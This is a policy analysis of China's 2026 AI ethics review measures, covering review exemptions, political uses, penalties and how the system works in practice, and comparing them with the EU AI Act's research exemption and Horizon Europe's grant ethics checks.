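A company that ran the same bots as a commercial service might avoid review by the expert panel. Under Article 26, a project may skip this review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and those rules also make ethics a condition. The industry ministry says in its explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that this will reduce the burden on companies.

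The exemption could cover much of the second category on the list, because other Chinese rules already require companies to file recommendation algorithms and generative AI services that can influence public opinion. It is reasonable not to make two authorities check the same thing, but companies tend to file shortly before a service opens to the public, when the model is already built. The company's own committee still has to review the project, so people the company appointed make the first decision.

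The measures do not require companies to submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says that they must. Such a requirement would usefully link the two systems, because a company that wanted to launch a product would have a strong reason to get the review done.

### Misuse and political control

The 2026 measures do not mention misuse by outsiders. Applicants must assess the risks of the technology's "expected application", and the toxicity team expects its model to help drug developers. A thoughtful committee could still raise the possibility of poisoning when weighing the project's risks against its benefits. The logging requirement might also help trace an abuser, at least while the developer runs the model. But neither the weighing of risks and benefits nor the logging requirement clearly obliges the committee to ask what an outsider could do with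 the published parameters.

The category on public opinion comes closest to covering deliberate misuse, because it would include bots that spread propaganda or impersonate voters. But a system's ability to influence or mobilise people triggers the review, whether or not it deceives anyone, so an app that helps tenants organise a protest could fall into the same category as a network of fake accounts. This is presumably part of the purpose, since the government restricts criticism and independent organising.

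CSET takes a similar view of the 2025 draft. Its introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the reviews as a way to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". The final measures still list public order, along with human dignity and health, among the interests that AI research might put at risk.

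A European ethics committee would recognise the measures' principles of fairness, privacy and human control, which have little to do with party rule. The measures also call for preventing "algorithmic exploitation", a term often used in China for apps that push delivery riders too hard. The system is therefore more than censorship, but it is weakest where the state itself might misuse the research. Surveillance isn't on the list for expert review, and a ministry organises that review when a central government institute needs it.

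The rules are even less clear about military research. The science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission helped issue the 2023 rules, but SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* doesn't list it among the ten bodies behind the 2026 measures. The 2023 rules say only that people should handle matters of national security and state secrets properly and lawfully.

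### Penalties

SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, notes that the 2026 measures add no new penalties. Authorities must punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list specific violations, including forging an approval, starting without one and going beyond what the committee approved, but they also leave the punishment to other laws.

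This makes the risk to a company hard to predict. If it skips the ethics review and also leaks personal data, the authorities can fine it for the leak. If it only skips the review, the most relevant law is probably the one on scientific progress, which lets authorities stop the research, recover public money and bar people from state-funded projects for a time. These penalties are serious for a university but less so for a company spending its own money.

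Institutions are also mainly responsible for investigating their own staff. A higher authority takes over when the institution or its head is the suspect. Chinese technology companies have other reasons to cooperate, because they depend on the same ministries for permits and filings. SESEC expects ethics compliance to become more important for access to the Chinese market.

The best-known Chinese research ethics case predates these rules. The scientist He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies in 2018, forged an ethics approval, and a court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice. An AI researcher who forged an approval might not have broken any comparable criminal law.

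### Evidence from practice

The government does not seem to have published totals for registered committees, refused projects or penalties under the 2023 rules. It should have at least some of these numbers, because institutions must register each committee within 30 days of setting it up and report on its work by 31 March every year. There should have been three rounds of reports by now.

Setting up enough committees would be a large task. By mid-2025, China had 1,365 undergraduate universities, 38,355 hospitals and about 504,000 officially recognised high-tech companies, according to *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026). Most don't do sensitive AI research, but if even 1% of the companies did, they would need about 5,000 committees with 35,000 seats in total, or many review centres.

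Government announcements suggest that the system is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). Its tasks include guiding institutions in setting up ethics committees, which the 2023 rules had already required of many of them, and "exploring" review centres. In late August a vice minister said only that multiple cities were being organised to carry out reviews (闫 (2026), in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

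Shanghai formed its first city-level science ethics committee in 2025, according to 上海市科学技术委员会, the city's science commission. In June 2026 the social network Soul App announced a committee on AI ethics and governance (澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026)). Neither announcement is evidence that a committee has rejected anything.

Another problem is that the committees vary widely in ability, according to Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities institute at Guangzhou Medical University. He says members need professional knowledge as well as ethical awareness. In 张 (2026), *AI与伦理*, he also warns researchers against complying only in form. Institutions that work together can accept each other's reviews, but Liu insists that this doesn't remove the need for review. He is talking mainly about medicine, where Chinese ethics committees have the most experience, so committees new to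 AI are unlikely to be better.

Software may fill part of the gap. At a conference in Shanghai in July, developers presented the second version of Yijian (一鉴), an AI agent that helps with ethics reviews and now covers medical AI (CCTV's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026)). It could help an inexperienced committee find missing documents, but it could also make it easier to approve projects that nobody has read carefully, especially if applicants use AI to write their risk assessments.

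### Chinese and foreign opinions

Chinese commentators have mostly praised the rules. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, credit the 2023 version with clarifying who is responsible and pioneering expert review of the riskiest work. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted by Yao (2026) in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, calls the 2026 measures an important extension and refinement of the country's system. Both opinions concern how the rules are written, and both appeared within months of the rules.

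Foreign observers also see merit in the measures. SESEC thinks they make Chinese AI governance more integrated and enforceable, despite the lack of new penalties. Carme Artigas, a former co-chair of the UN's advisory body on AI, told CCTV that other countries could learn a lot from China's approach. Geopolitechs compares the continuing reviews to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the procedure on paper, but a drug company can't appoint the body that approves its drug.

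American review boards can stop a study even though they are usually internal, so an internal committee isn't necessarily weak. Its members need to know that someone will support them if they refuse an important project. The Chinese government could provide some of that support by publishing the number of refusals each year and having outside experts recheck a random sample of approvals.

### The European Union's research exemption

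The EU's AI Act has much larger fines but exempts almost all research. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. SESEC sees China's list as similar to the Act's high-risk categories, but the Chinese list only determines who reviews a project, while the Act attaches detailed duties to high-risk products.

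The exemption protects academic freedom and spares laboratories from product rules for experiments that may never be released. Its weakness is that it depends on the developer's purpose. A model made purely for science can still help a poisoner, and a university that publishes such a model free for other scientists may well remain outside the Act.

The ethics checks on EU research grants cover part of this gap. Under Horizon Europe, the current funding programme, the European Commission screens applicants' self-assessments, which include any use of AI, and sends serious or complex cases to ethics experts. It can also check projects under way, and it must reject or end work it finds ethically unacceptable.

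| | China's measures | EU AI Act | EU grant checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before release | Covered if it may pose ethical risks | Mostly exempt | Covered |
| Privately funded work | Covered | Same exemption | Not covered |
| First reviewer | The institution's committee or a review centre | None for exempt research | The applicant, then the Commission |
| Power to stop a project | Yes | None over exempt research | Can refuse or end the grant |
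| Guidance on misuse by outsiders | None specific | None for exempt research | Yes |

The grant checks are better designed to guard against misuse than the Chinese reviews. The people who make the decision work for the funder, and the Commission tells applicants to consider how their results could be misused. But the grant checks cover far fewer projects. A French laboratory that built the toxicity model with a Horizon grant would have to explain how it planned to prevent misuse. If a French company funded the same model, neither the grant checks nor the AI Act would require that explanation before the research was finished.
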